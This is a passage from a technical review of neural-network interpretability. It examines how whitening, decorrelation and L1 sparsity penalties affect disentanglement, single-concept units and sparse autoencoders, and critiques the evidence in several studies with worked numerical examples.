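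They also measured disentanglement on 737,280 simple images that differ in shape, size, orientation and horizontal and vertical position. The measure works as follows:

1. Choose one factor, such as size, and collect images that share the same value of it but differ in the others.
2. Encode the images and divide each latent variable by its overall standard deviation.
3. Find the variable that varies least across these images.
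4. Repeat this many times for all the factors, and count how often one can correctly guess the chosen factor from the variable found in step 3.

The original autoencoder scored 80.0 and the whitened one 85.0. FactorVAE, which adds a penalty on dependence between latent variables, scored 82.0. Unlike the meta-analyses, this measure compares single variables with known factors, so it is relevant to the claim. Step 2 also removes differences in scale, so any gain must come from the PCA rotation and not from equalising the variances.

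Even so, mixed variables can get a perfect score. The earlier units x₁ = 0.894s₁ + 0.447s₂ and x₂ = 0.447s₁ + 0.894s₂ both respond to both factors. Their variances are 0.2 and 0.8 with s₁ fixed, and 0.8 and 0.2 with s₂ fixed. The variable that varies least therefore always identifies the fixed factor, and the score is 100%. PCA whitening turns the units into 0.707(s₁ + s₂) and 0.707(s₂ − s₁), which both have variance 0.5 whichever factor is fixed. The score falls to 50%, which is chance for two factors.

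PCA whitening can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether the factors lie along the principal axes. Two factors with equal variance, such as horizontal and vertical position, are unlikely to do so, because the principal axes are then arbitrary. Hahn and Choi did not report the number of runs or the spread of the scores. A gain of five points is weak evidence, since Locatello and colleagues later found that the random seed strongly affects such scores.

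The paper also interprets a few large eigenvalues as a sign that the original variables were strongly correlated, but uncorrelated variables with unequal variances produce the same pattern. Unequal variances are plausible here because an autoencoder with ten variables for five factors may well leave some of the variables almost unused.

### Saliency maps

*SaliencyDecor* tests the claim that correlated units blur saliency maps. It builds on the training method in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021). At each training step, that method finds the pixels with the smallest gradients, where small changes affect the output least, and replaces them with random values. It then penalises the network if its prediction changes, which teaches the network to ignore unimportant pixels.

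*SaliencyDecor* adds ZCA whitening in groups of 64 units and a decorrelation penalty. The total loss is

classification loss + 0.1 × (change in prediction after masking) + 0.01 × (decorrelation penalty).

The main numerical test of the maps, on handwritten digits, removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means accuracy falls faster, which suggests that the map found pixels the network needed. The ablation, which tests whitening separately, measures only accuracy, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

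| Training method | Masking score on digits (lower is better) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5353.33 | 94.59% |
| Saliency-guided | 4458.52 | 92.77% |
| Whitening alone (DBN) | Not reported | 81.40% |
| *SaliencyDecor* | 3707.19 | 95.12% |

Adding decorrelation to saliency-guided training lowered the masking score by 17%. But there is no score for whitening alone, so it is unclear whether decorrelation improves saliency maps without the masking.

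Deletion scores are also hard to compare between networks. Suppose one network can recognise a digit from either of two pixels, while another relies on only one of them. Both saliency maps may be perfectly accurate, but removing a single pixel harms only the second network. A lower score can therefore mean that the network depends on fewer pixels, which saliency-guided training encourages. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) also lists the lack of a valid comparison between models as a weakness of deletion tests.

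Ismail and colleagues restricted the test to handwritten digits, where the black background is a natural replacement for a removed pixel. Removing a patch from a photograph creates an image unlike any in the training data, which alone may lower accuracy. For photographs, *SaliencyDecor* shows example maps that look sharper and focus more on the object, but it reports no masking scores.

The proposed explanation also has a problem, because an input gradient depends on the function the whole network computes, not on the coordinates of a hidden layer. Whitening a hidden layer of a trained network and reversing the whitening in the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged for every image, and therefore the saliency map too. Correlation between units thus cannot blur the map by itself. Whitening can sharpen the map only by changing what the network learns, much as it changed the brain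 classifier only through the penalty. A sharper map also does not show that any hidden unit responds to a single concept.

### Why whitening alone reduced accuracy

The loss of 13 percentage points with DBN is surprising, because a single DBN module had slightly improved accuracy in earlier residual networks. *SaliencyDecor* does not state which layers DBN replaced, and DBN's position matters a lot. Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with whitening in more and more places. With batch normalisation alone, the network reached 70.31% accuracy.

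| Whitening method | First normalisation layer only | Also before the final classifier | Also in every second normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 70.62% | Numerically unstable | Numerically unstable |
| Cholesky | 70.55% | 70.89% | 68.56% |
| IterNorm | 70.63% | 71.33% | 71.62% |

Whitening one layer helped a little with every method. Whitening many layers helped only with IterNorm, which whitens incompletely, and replacing every batch normalisation layer with IterNorm worked no better than replacing just one. A network that uses DBN throughout could therefore do much worse than one with a single DBN module.

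Estimation noise is another possible cause. *SaliencyDecor* used batches of 128 images, which supply only 128 examples each once the network has averaged over all positions in an image. By the earlier approximation, noise from the estimated correlations is then about 12% of the signal's variance for groups of 64 units. But *SaliencyDecor*'s own method used the same group and batch sizes and reached 95.12%, so noise alone explains the loss only if DBN was in different layers or the masking somehow compensated.

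The damage could also have occurred after training, because DBN averages whitening matrices instead of covariance matrices. With PCA whitening in one layer, averaging the whitening matrices lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' network from 70.01% to 59.93%. It made almost no difference for ZCA in the first layer, though it might matter more in deeper layers with fewer examples. Training accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, but the ablation includes only test accuracy.

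*SaliencyDecor* concludes that the benefits come from combining whitening with masking, but placement seems at least as likely to explain the poor DBN result. Raising the weight of the decorrelation penalty a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, lowered accuracy only from 95.17% to 95.02%. The version for vision transformers uses whitening only to compute the penalty, and its classifier does not use the whitened features.

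### Correlation between units and similarity between inputs

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim about decorrelation and single units. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, they treat decorrelated activations as a sign of monosemantic units. Their method, DecPO, adds a decorrelation penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely.

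Their argument starts from superposition. Let X be a table with one row per feature and one column per text, and let the columns of W be the features' directions in a layer. The activations are then Z = WX. If no two features overlap, WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D. Yan and colleagues also assume that XᵀX = I, and conclude that

ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D.

They infer that a diagonal ZᵀZ indicates monosemantic units. But the last equality does not always hold. For example, if D has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and X is a rotation by 45 degrees, XᵀDX has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it. The equality holds if each text contains exactly one feature, but real texts contain many.

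A diagonal WᵀW would not make the units monosemantic either, because features can be orthogonal to each other without lying along the unit axes. For example, the units (cat + car)/√2 and (cat − car)/√2 satisfy the condition, but each mixes both features. If there are more features than units, WᵀW can be diagonal only if the layer drops some features. Decorrelating the units instead would not rule out superposition, as the example of three features in two units showed.

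The argument also switches between comparing units, with ZZᵀ, and comparing examples (here, texts), with ZᵀZ. These matrices correspond to XXᵀ and XᵀX in the study of whitened inputs. The reported measure compares texts, since it is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs, over 1,000 texts from each data set.

Similarity between inputs can change while the correlation between units stays the same. Suppose one text gives the activations (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so the measure is 1. Adding 10 to both units for every text gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a similarity of 0.995, so the measure drops to 0.005. This shift doesn't change the covariance of the units or what each one responds to. A rise in the measure after DPO may therefore mean only that the activations share a smaller common component.

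Conversely, inputs can be completely dissimilar while units duplicate each other. With four units, let two texts give the activations

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

The two vectors are orthogonal, so the measure is 1, its value for perfect decorrelation. But the first unit always equals the third, and the second always equals the fourth.

The distinction matters less for the training penalty, which Yan and colleagues write as ‖zzᵀ − I‖². For a table Z of d units and m texts,

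‖ZᵀZ − I‖² − ‖ZZᵀ − I‖² = m − d,

because the two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The difference is constant, so both versions push the activations in the same direction during training. The same applies to the penalty in *SaliencyDecor*, which as printed also compares examples. But when a batch has fewer texts than the layer has units, the penalty can reach its minimum while some units remain copies of each other, as in the example with four units.

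### Other evidence for DecPO

Yan and colleagues support their similarity-based measure with a second one, which multiplies the size of a unit's input weights by its bias. In a toy model, this product falls as the unit's layer stores more features in two dimensions. After DPO, the product rose in the early layers of three GPT-2 models, and the similarity-based measure followed a comparable trend in Llama 2. The team took this agreement as validation, but they could not compare the two measures on Llama 2 because Llama models have no bias terms. They also noted that the product was inconsistent across models of different sizes.

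They also report that DecPO made activations sparser than DPO did, but they measured sparseness by the variance across a layer's units, which is a poor proxy. The activations (1, −1, 1, −1) have a variance of 1 with every unit active, while (2, 0, 0, 0), which has the same norm but only one active unit, has a variance of 0.75. Doubling all activations would also quadruple the variance without switching any unit off.

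The closest they come to examining units directly is a table of the words associated with prominent units in Llama 2 after DecPO. In the early layers these are mostly word fragments. In the last layer they form clear themes, such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked" after training on toxic text, or "grateful", "angry" and "proud" after training on text about emotions. The table omits the original model and ordinary DPO, so it does not show that decorrelation produced these themes. Units in the last layer affect the choice of the next word almost directly, so they would probably be easier to describe in words in any version of the model.

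DecPO did improve the models' answers. When GPT-3.5 judged whether answers to toxic prompts met the stated criteria, the score rose from 44 with DPO to 56 with DecPO for the base version of Llama 2, from 30 to 43 for the chat version, and only from 56 to 57 for Llama 3. These gains are evidence that the penalty helps preference training, perhaps by reducing overfitting, as Yan and colleagues suggest. Nobody measured how selective the units were, so the results do not show that monosemantic units caused the improvement.

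A later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), nonetheless repeats the proposal that decorrelation is an effective indicator of monosemanticity. Another, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), is more cautious. It contrasts Yan and colleagues' results with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that reducing monosemanticity improved performance, and leaves open whether to encourage monosemantic units. Settling that question would require scoring the same units for selectivity before and after decorrelation, for example by testing how well each unit distinguishes one concept from unrelated ones.

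## L1 activation penalties compared with decorrelation

Yan and colleagues reported that their decorrelation penalty also made activations sparser. An L1 activation penalty encourages sparseness directly. It equals λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), where a₁, a₂ and so on are a layer's activations and λ sets the strength. Each term involves one unit, whereas the terms of a decorrelation penalty involve pairs of units.

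### How L1 changes activations

The L1 penalty λ|a| has a derivative of λ for a positive activation and −λ for a negative one, so it pushes every active unit towards zero with the same force, however small its activation. An L2 penalty of ½λa² pushes with a force of λa, which shrinks with the activation, so it rarely makes an activation exactly zero.

Suppose the rest of the loss is ½(a − t)², where t is the best activation for the task. With an L1 penalty, the best activation is t − λ if t is above λ, and 0 if t is between −λ and λ. With λ = 0.5, a target of 0.4 gives an activation of 0, and a target of 3 gives 2.5. An L2 penalty of the same strength gives 0.27 and 2. L1 switches off the weak unit, but it also reduces a useful unit by 0.5. Aljundi, Rohrbach and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Selfless Sequential Learning*, call this a weakness of L1, because the equal pressure on all active units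 leads to small activations across the network.

As with DeCov, the covariance penalty described earlier, a network can lower the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations. Dividing the activations of a ReLU layer by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but cuts the L1 penalty by 90%. A penalty on the squared weights limits this shrinkage but doesn't prevent it. If the network scales its activations by s, the L1 term is proportional to s and the weight term to 1/s², so the total is lowest at some intermediate s. Making the L1 coefficient λ eight times larger then halves the best s, even if the same units stay active.

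An L1 activation penalty alone does not discourage duplicate units. A network can replace a unit that has activation a with two copies that each have activation a/2 and keep the old outgoing weight. The activations still sum to a, so the penalty is unchanged, even though the two copies have a correlation of 1. L1 does favour a single unit if the sum of the squared outgoing weights has to stay the same, because each copy then needs an activation of a/√2 and the L1 sum rises to about 1.41a.

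### Using L1 to choose a rotation

Whitening prevents a network from lowering an L1 penalty just by shrinking its activations, because every unit must have a variance of 1. It does not determine the rotation of the units, but an L1 penalty on the whitened units can. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources with mean 0 and variance 1. The units s₁ and s₂ are white, and so are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which are the same sources rotated by 45 degrees. Minimising the L1 penalty selects the pair with the smaller sum of mean absolute activations.

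Sparse signals are often modelled with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. A Laplace variable with variance 1 has a mean absolute value of 1/√2, or 0.707, so the two separate units total 1.414. The sum of two such variables has a mean absolute value 1.5 times that of one. Dividing this value by √2 gives 0.75 for each mixed unit, for a total of 1.5. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the separate units.

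A uniform source with variance 1 ranges from −√3 to √3 and has a mean absolute value of 0.866, so two such sources have a total of 1.732. Their sum has a triangular distribution with a mean absolute value of 1.155. Dividing by √2 to restore unit variance gives 0.816 for each mixed unit and a total of 1.633, so the L1 penalty here is lower when the sources are mixed.

The table adds Gaussian sources and features that are either present or absent, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

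| Sources | Separate units | Rotated by 45 degrees | L1 favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.414 | 1.500 | Separate units |
| Gaussian | 1.596 | 1.596 | Neither |
| Uniform | 1.732 | 1.633 | Mixed units |
| Present in 50% of examples | 2.000 | 1.414 | Mixed units |
| Present in 1% of examples | 0.398 | 0.419 | Separate units |

If each feature is present in a share p of the examples, with p at most one half, the L1 total for the mixed units is (3 − 2p)/2.83 times the total for the separate units. The separate units therefore have the lower penalty only if p is below about 8.6%. In the earlier example, where half the images contained a cat and half contained a car, the penalty would be lower for the units cat + car and cat − car.

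Searching for the rotation with the smallest L1 sum is a form of independent component analysis that assumes sparse sources, and it finds the right rotation only if that assumption holds. Centring makes this condition stricter, because after whitening a unit for a rare feature outputs a small negative number whenever the feature is absent, and each of those outputs adds to the L1 sum.

### Nonnegative activations

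A ReLU cannot output negative numbers, which can reverse the preference for mixing. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied networks with nonnegative activations and low activity energy (the mean squared activation summed over the units).

In the example with two uniform sources, suppose we add to each unit the smallest constant that keeps it from going below zero. This shift is 1.73 for a separate unit, whose minimum is −1.73, and 2.45 for a mixed unit, which falls to −2.45 when both sources are at their extremes. Each unit's mean squared activation is its variance plus the square of its shift. Summed over both units, this energy is 8 for the separate units and 14 for the mixed ones.

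The same argument applies in general. Suppose a unit outputs M₁e₁ + M₂e₂ plus a constant, where e₁ and e₂ are independent factors that range from −a to a. The constant must be at least a(|M₁| + |M₂|), while the variance depends on M₁² + M₂². For a given variance, the constant is smallest when one of the two weights is zero.

In this linear setting, the L1 penalty favors separate units, as the energy penalty does. No activation is negative, so each unit's mean absolute activation equals its shift, and these total 3.46 for the separate units and 4.90 for the mixed ones. The change from mixing to separation therefore comes from nonnegativity under either penalty.

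Whittington and colleagues extended the argument to networks that observe only mixtures of the factors. They later corrected this second theorem, which in its corrected form makes these assumptions:

- The factors are independent, with mean 0, equal variance and the same symmetric range.
- The data are x = De, where the columns of D are at right angles and have equal length.
- The activations are a linear function of the factors, z = Me + b, and are never negative.
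- A linear read-out Wz plus a constant reproduces the data exactly, and the sum of the squared entries of W is fixed.

Under these conditions, in every representation with the lowest possible energy, each unit responds to at most one factor, and the units together cover all the factors. Several units may share a factor. Four copies of a unit, each with half its activity and half its outgoing weights, have the same total energy as the original but twice the L1 sum. The size of W is fixed because otherwise the network could keep shrinking the activations towards zero and enlarging W to compensate, so there would be no lowest energy.

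The original version did not require the activations to be linear in the factors, but the corrected paper gives a counterexample showing that this requirement is necessary. Let e₁ and e₂ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four ReLU units output the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v. Subtracting the second unit from the first recovers u, and subtracting the fourth from the third recovers v, so a linear read-out can still reproduce the data. All four units mix the two factors, yet their total energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear representation with the same read-out size.

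Splitting e₁ and e₂ into positive and negative parts also gives an energy of 2/3, so with units of this kind, energy is the same for clean and mixed axes. The L1 penalty differs, because the four activations add up to |u| + |v|, the quantity in the table above. For these uniform factors, it averages 1 for the clean units and 0.94 for the mixed ones, so L1 is again lower for mixed units despite the ReLU. A network with ReLU units can build such pairs, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will learn separate units.

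The paper's simulations nevertheless support combining nonnegativity with low energy. In one, a network with one hidden layer of 188 linear units received a rotated mixture of six independent uniform factors. When training penalised negative activations, activity energy and squared weights, the hidden units separated the factors. Dropping any one of the three penalties left the factors mixed. An L1 penalty on activations did not separate them at any of several strengths, and neither did sparsity on the weights. The paper explains the L1 result geometrically. An L1 penalty favours activations inside a diamond with corners on the unit axes, and a square cloud of uniform data fits best inside that diamond when rotated by 45 degrees.

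L1 did work in a simulation with six categories, only one of which was present at a time. Both the L1 penalty and the full set of constraints produced units that responded to single categories. Decorrelation is less suitable for such data. If the categories are equally common, units that each respond to exactly one category have a correlation of −0.2 with each other, so a decorrelation loss such as DeCov would penalize them.

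Deep ReLU networks with the three constraints separated the factors in every layer when the data were a linear mixture. When Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs, only the later layers separated them. They also trained variational autoencoders on Shapes3D, a set of simple images with six known factors. Their constraints generally gave higher disentanglement scores than β-VAE, a standard method that puts more weight on making the latent variables independent, and adding a ReLU also improved β-VAE. Because these scores compare individual units with known factors, they show that networks can learn to represent factors in separate units without a decorrelation term. However, the factors were independent by design, and the concepts in photographs or text rarely are.

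### L1 and DeCov in continual learning

Aljundi and colleagues compared L1 and DeCov directly, in networks that learn a series of tasks without access to earlier data. Such networks tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones. The team reasoned that sparse activations would leave more units free for later tasks. In all the comparisons described here, they also used Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on.

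A third proposed penalty sums the products hᵢhⱼ over all pairs of different units and averages the result over the examples. It pushes a unit's activation down harder when the other units are more active, much as neighbouring neurons in the brain inhibit each other. It is zero only if at most one unit is active for each example.

The paper describes this as combining sparsity with decorrelation, but the two aims can conflict. If two units are independently on half the time, with an activation of 1, their covariance is 0 but their average product is 0.25. If each is on exactly when the other is off, their average product is 0 but their correlation is −1. The DeCov penalty would be lower for the first pair, and the inhibition penalty would be lower for the second.

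Two refinements make the penalty less strict. A local version mainly penalises pairs of units close together in the layer, so several distant units can be active at once. A discount largely exempts units from inhibition if they matter for earlier tasks. The table shows the average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one. The digit series consisted of ordinary handwritten digits followed by four versions with scrambled pixels, and the CIFAR-100 series divided 100 classes of photographs into ten tasks.

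| Penalty added to MAS | Digits, 128 units | Digits, 64 units | CIFAR-100, 256 units | CIFAR-100, 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.67% | 90.72% | 55.06% | 55.30% |
| Inhibition | 95.79% | 94.89% | 55.30% | 55.75% |
| Local inhibition | 95.95% | 94.87% | 56.06% | 55.79% |
| Inhibition with discount | 95.90% | 93.82% | 61.00% | 60.90% |
| Local inhibition with discount | 95.83% | 93.89% | 63.30% | 61.16% |

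On the digits, L1, DeCov and inhibition all did better than penalties on the weights, and with 64 units L1 came very close to the full inhibition penalty. On the harder photographs, L1 did worse, and the full inhibition penalty scored about two percentage points higher than DeCov. With 128 units on CIFAR-100, L1 seemed to harm performance while DeCov still helped. The team attributed this to L1 suppressing activations that earlier tasks needed. For the larger network, the paper's text reports an improvement with L1, but a figure caption states that L1 does not help.

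The inhibition penalty's lead over DeCov is weak evidence for combining sparsity with decorrelation. On CIFAR-100, inhibition without the discount added at most one point, so nearly all of the gain depended on the discount, which protects units used by earlier tasks. The L1 and DeCov penalties had no such discount. A fairer test would have applied it to all three penalties.

The experiment also does not measure readability. A histogram from the first task shows that the full penalty left many units with an average activation near zero, while the averages for L1 and DeCov were more spread out. But a unit that is rarely active can still respond to several unrelated things.

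### Decorrelation and a target firing rate

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, compared decorrelation with homeostasis, a rule that keeps activations sparse. The study did not include an L1 penalty. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later performs well on new data. Homeostasis raises a unit's threshold if the unit is active on more than 12% of examples and lowers it if the unit is active less often. The rule depends on how often a unit is active, regardless of the size of its activation, so moderately shrinking activations does not satisfy it.

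One task used 200 training points from four clusters in 40,000 dimensions, with two clusters in each class and about 5% of the training labels flipped. Networks with none of the study's seven mechanisms memorised the training points but did not reach perfect test accuracy within 5,000 steps. The same was true of networks with decorrelation alone. Networks with homeostasis alone reached perfect test accuracy after 2,571 steps on average. On a second task, where the label was the product of three of 40 inputs, homeostasis alone cut the time to perfect test accuracy from 137 passes through the data to 69.

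Leon also measured specialisation, which is 1 if a unit is active for only one cluster and 0 if it is equally active for all four. In the first task, specialisation averaged 0.105 with no mechanisms, 0.083 with decorrelation alone, and 0.720 with all seven mechanisms. In a version of that network with 65% of the first-layer connections removed, it was 0.429 with the decorrelation penalty and 0.433 without it.

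Decorrelation therefore did not improve specialisation here, but the penalty was weak. It was 0.002 times the average squared correlation, so it could add at most 0.002 to the loss. A stronger penalty or an exact whitening layer might have had more effect. Specialisation is also only a partial substitute for readability, because it measures whether a unit prefers one of four known clusters, not whether a person could tell what the unit responds to.

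### Do sparse activations make units monosemantic?

L1 activation penalties can produce disentangled features in small artificial networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated examples from 512 features, each present with a probability of 1 in 64, and randomly compressed each example into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units to recover the original features. They counted a unit as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when the features were presented one at a time.

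Networks with the same loss could have very different numbers of monosemantic units, depending on the learning rate. Starting the units' biases at −1, so that a unit needs a strong input to become active, reliably produced highly monosemantic networks. An L1 penalty of the right strength made networks about as monosemantic, at a similar or slightly higher loss. A stronger penalty made the network worse at the task, and a weaker one left more units polysemantic.

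This is the clearest evidence that L1 can produce monosemantic units, but the conditions favored L1 because the features were rare and there were twice as many units as features. In tests of the bias method, monosemantic units almost disappeared once examples contained about twice as many active features as the input had dimensions. This result fits the calculation above, in which L1 separates rare features and mixes common ones. Jermyn and colleagues did not test decorrelation.

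L1 can also create polysemantic units even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) calls this incidental polysemanticity. The L1 penalty is lower when a feature is stored in one unit, because a direction of (1, 0) has an L1 sum of 1 and an equally long direction of (0.71, 0.71) has a sum of 1.41. Training therefore tends to strengthen the unit that responded most to a feature at the start, and this may be the same unit for two features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, about five pairs would share a unit, even though at least 900 units would be free. Training may separate some of these pairs, but others can remain. Whitening would not reliably separate them either, because a unit that carries two features need not be correlated with any other unit.

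In language models, the most direct evidence on readability comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an activation function that multiplies each activation by its softmax, a share between 0 and 1 that is much larger for the strongest activations. The function turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many units.

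In blinded tests, people could quickly form a clear idea of what 60% of the units responded to, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. The new function alone made a model perform like one that was 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step afterwards restored the performance, but that step rescales each activation vector and can enlarge the weak, spread-out signals that the function has reduced. Larger weights can offset the effect of an L1 penalty in a similar way. The team found evidence that some features survived as these spread-out signals and became even harder to interpret.

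In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained language models with the most extreme sparsity, allowing only one unit to be active at a time. This rules out superposition because features cannot overlap, yet some units were still polysemantic. The team explained this with a model that has a single on–off unit. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines the next token, the piece of text that the model must predict. If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and must otherwise guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

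An L1 penalty could change this result, but it would make the model's predictions worse. If the unit outputs 1 when it is on, the penalty is λ/4 for responding to A alone and λ/2 for responding to both features. The monosemantic unit then has the lowest total loss when λ is between 0.52 and 2.25. Above 2.25, a unit that never switches on has the lowest loss. This assumes that the unit cannot shrink its output, which would let it respond to both features with almost no penalty. A decorrelation penalty has no effect in this example because there is no second unit to compare.

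Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse activations would not make language models fully monosemantic. Their argument depends on the loss language models use to predict tokens and need not apply to squared error, which Jermyn and colleagues used in their toy networks. This difference may explain why L1 did well in those networks. It is also one reason Bricken's team turned to sparse autoencoders, which minimise squared error on the activations of a trained model.

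A more recent approach makes the weights sparse instead of the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining parts often contained units that matched natural concepts, joined by a few understandable connections. Sparser weights made the models less capable, though larger models improved the trade-off. The team could not yet keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

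By contrast, sparse weights did not separate the factors in the small linear networks of Whittington and colleagues. But Gao and colleagues asked a different question. They examined the small parts of a model that carry out a given task, which can be understandable even if many other units are not.

None of these studies compares how readable single units are under L1 and under whitening in the same network, so the table combines the calculations above with results from separate experiments.

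| | L1 activation penalty | Whitening |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | Each activation separately | The variances and covariances of all units |
| Can the network evade it by rescaling? | Yes, unless something else fixes the scale | No, every variance is 1 |
| Does it remove duplicate units? | Only if the outgoing weights are limited | Yes, if the whitening is nearly complete |
| Does it choose a rotation? | Yes, according to the shape of the distributions | No, the whitening method sets it |
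| Independent, rare features | Favours separate units | No preference |
| Independent, common features | Can favour mixed units | No preference |
| Clean units for correlated concepts | Does not penalise the correlation | Mixes them |
| More features than units | Cannot give each feature its own unit | Cannot give each feature its own unit |
| Computation | A sum of absolute values | A covariance matrix and its inverse square root or a factorisation |
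| Evidence on single units | Monosemantic units in toy networks, but polysemantic units in language models with one active unit at a time | Single-concept axes mainly with labels or an added rotation |

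## Whitening before sparse autoencoders in trained language models

When a layer stores more features than it has units, some features must share units, even with an L1 penalty or whitening. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by adding units outside the model. The model's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a dictionary of many more directions than the layer has dimensions. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and only a few should be active for any input. Researchers can whiten the activations before training the autoencoder and reverse the whitening afterwards.

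The earlier example of three features in two units shows why a larger dictionary helps. The layer stores a, b and c as directions 120 degrees apart. If only a is present, with strength 1, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0. If a and b are both present with strength 1, the outputs are ½, ½ and 0, so they identify the right features but halve their strength.

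Olshausen and Field whitened photographs in their 1996 study of sparse codes for natural images, and whitening became a standard step in sparse coding. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) applied ZCA whitening to small image patches before building a dictionary of 1,600 entries. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (2016) learned dictionaries from whitened patches with twice as many entries as dimensions. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) revived the step for language models in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*.

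### How whitening changes the autoencoder

A basic sparse autoencoder computes features f from activations x, and a reconstruction x̂ from the features:

f = ReLU(Ax + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the features' activations. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations for each input instead of using an L1 penalty.

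Saraswatula and Klindt added whitening as follows:

1. Before training, collect a sample of activations and compute their mean μ and a PCA whitening matrix W, which then stay fixed.
2. Compute the features from W(x − μ), and apply the L1 penalty or the Top-K rule to them.
3. Decode the features into whitened activations.
4. Multiply by W⁻¹, add μ, and measure the error against the original activations.

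An autoencoder without whitening can compute exactly the same functions as one with it, because its encoder and decoder can absorb the whitening matrix W and its inverse W⁻¹. As with the brain-scan classifiers, whitening therefore affects the result only by changing how the sparsity rule applies and how training proceeds.

The effect of whitening on the sparsity rule depends on the type of autoencoder. Suppose every column of D has length 1, a common constraint that stops the network from avoiding the L1 penalty. To contribute an amount c along a principal axis with variance v, a feature then needs an activation of c without whitening and c/√v with it. In the example with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, a contribution of 1 needs an activation of 0.75 along the first axis and 2.24 along the second, so the L1 penalty is three times as high for the second axis.

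Top-K has the opposite tendency, because it keeps the largest activations. Suppose one feature contributes 1 along the strong axis, another contributes 0.5 along the weak axis, and k = 1. Without whitening, the autoencoder keeps the larger contribution, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. With whitening, the activations are 0.75 and 1.12, so it keeps the smaller contribution and the squared error is 1. Whitening could make a Top-K autoencoder record weak signals that it would otherwise drop, but reconstruct the input less accurately.

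### The two-dimensional simulation

Saraswatula and Klindt argue that whitening the data makes the dictionary with the sparsest codes the correct one. They generated 10,000 points from two sparse sources, mixed them with a random matrix, and tried every pair of dictionary directions on a grid, with 1,024 angles for each direction. For each of the roughly one million pairs, they computed how sparse the resulting code was and how closely the directions matched the true ones. The sparsest codes came from the wrong directions before whitening, but from the most accurate directions after it.

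The two-unit example gives the same result. Two independent Laplace sources with variance 1 leak equally into each other's units, with directions (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The correct dictionary has an L1 sum of 1.41, but the principal axes, which represent the sum and difference of the sources, have a sum of 1.34, so minimizing L1 selects the mixed features. After whitening, the correct directions are at right angles and have the lower L1 sum, as in the earlier comparison of rotations.

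This advantage depends on the sources being independent. Suppose instead that the two units are already clean and track two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, such as foot length and height. Before whitening, the L1 sum for the clean directions is 12% higher than for the principal axes. After whitening, it is 67% higher, so the penalty pushes harder towards mixed features. Many concepts in text occur together, so this case may be common.

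The simulation also had only as many features as dimensions, so it left out superposition, the main reason for using a sparse autoencoder. It mapped the possible solutions without training anything, so it did not test the paper's claim that whitening speeds up training and leads to better solutions. The claim is still plausible, given the earlier results on gradient descent.

### Results on SAEBench

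The main experiment used layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small research model with 768 dimensions per layer, and layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304. Saraswatula and Klindt trained autoencoders with 16,384 and 65,536 features on 500 million tokens. The ReLU autoencoders used three strengths of L1 penalty, and the Top-K autoencoders used k = 80 or 160. They scored the autoencoders on the tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced in *SAEBench* (2025).

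Two of the five scores concern reconstruction. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. The loss score measures how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations, with 1 meaning no harm. The other three concern single features or small groups of them:

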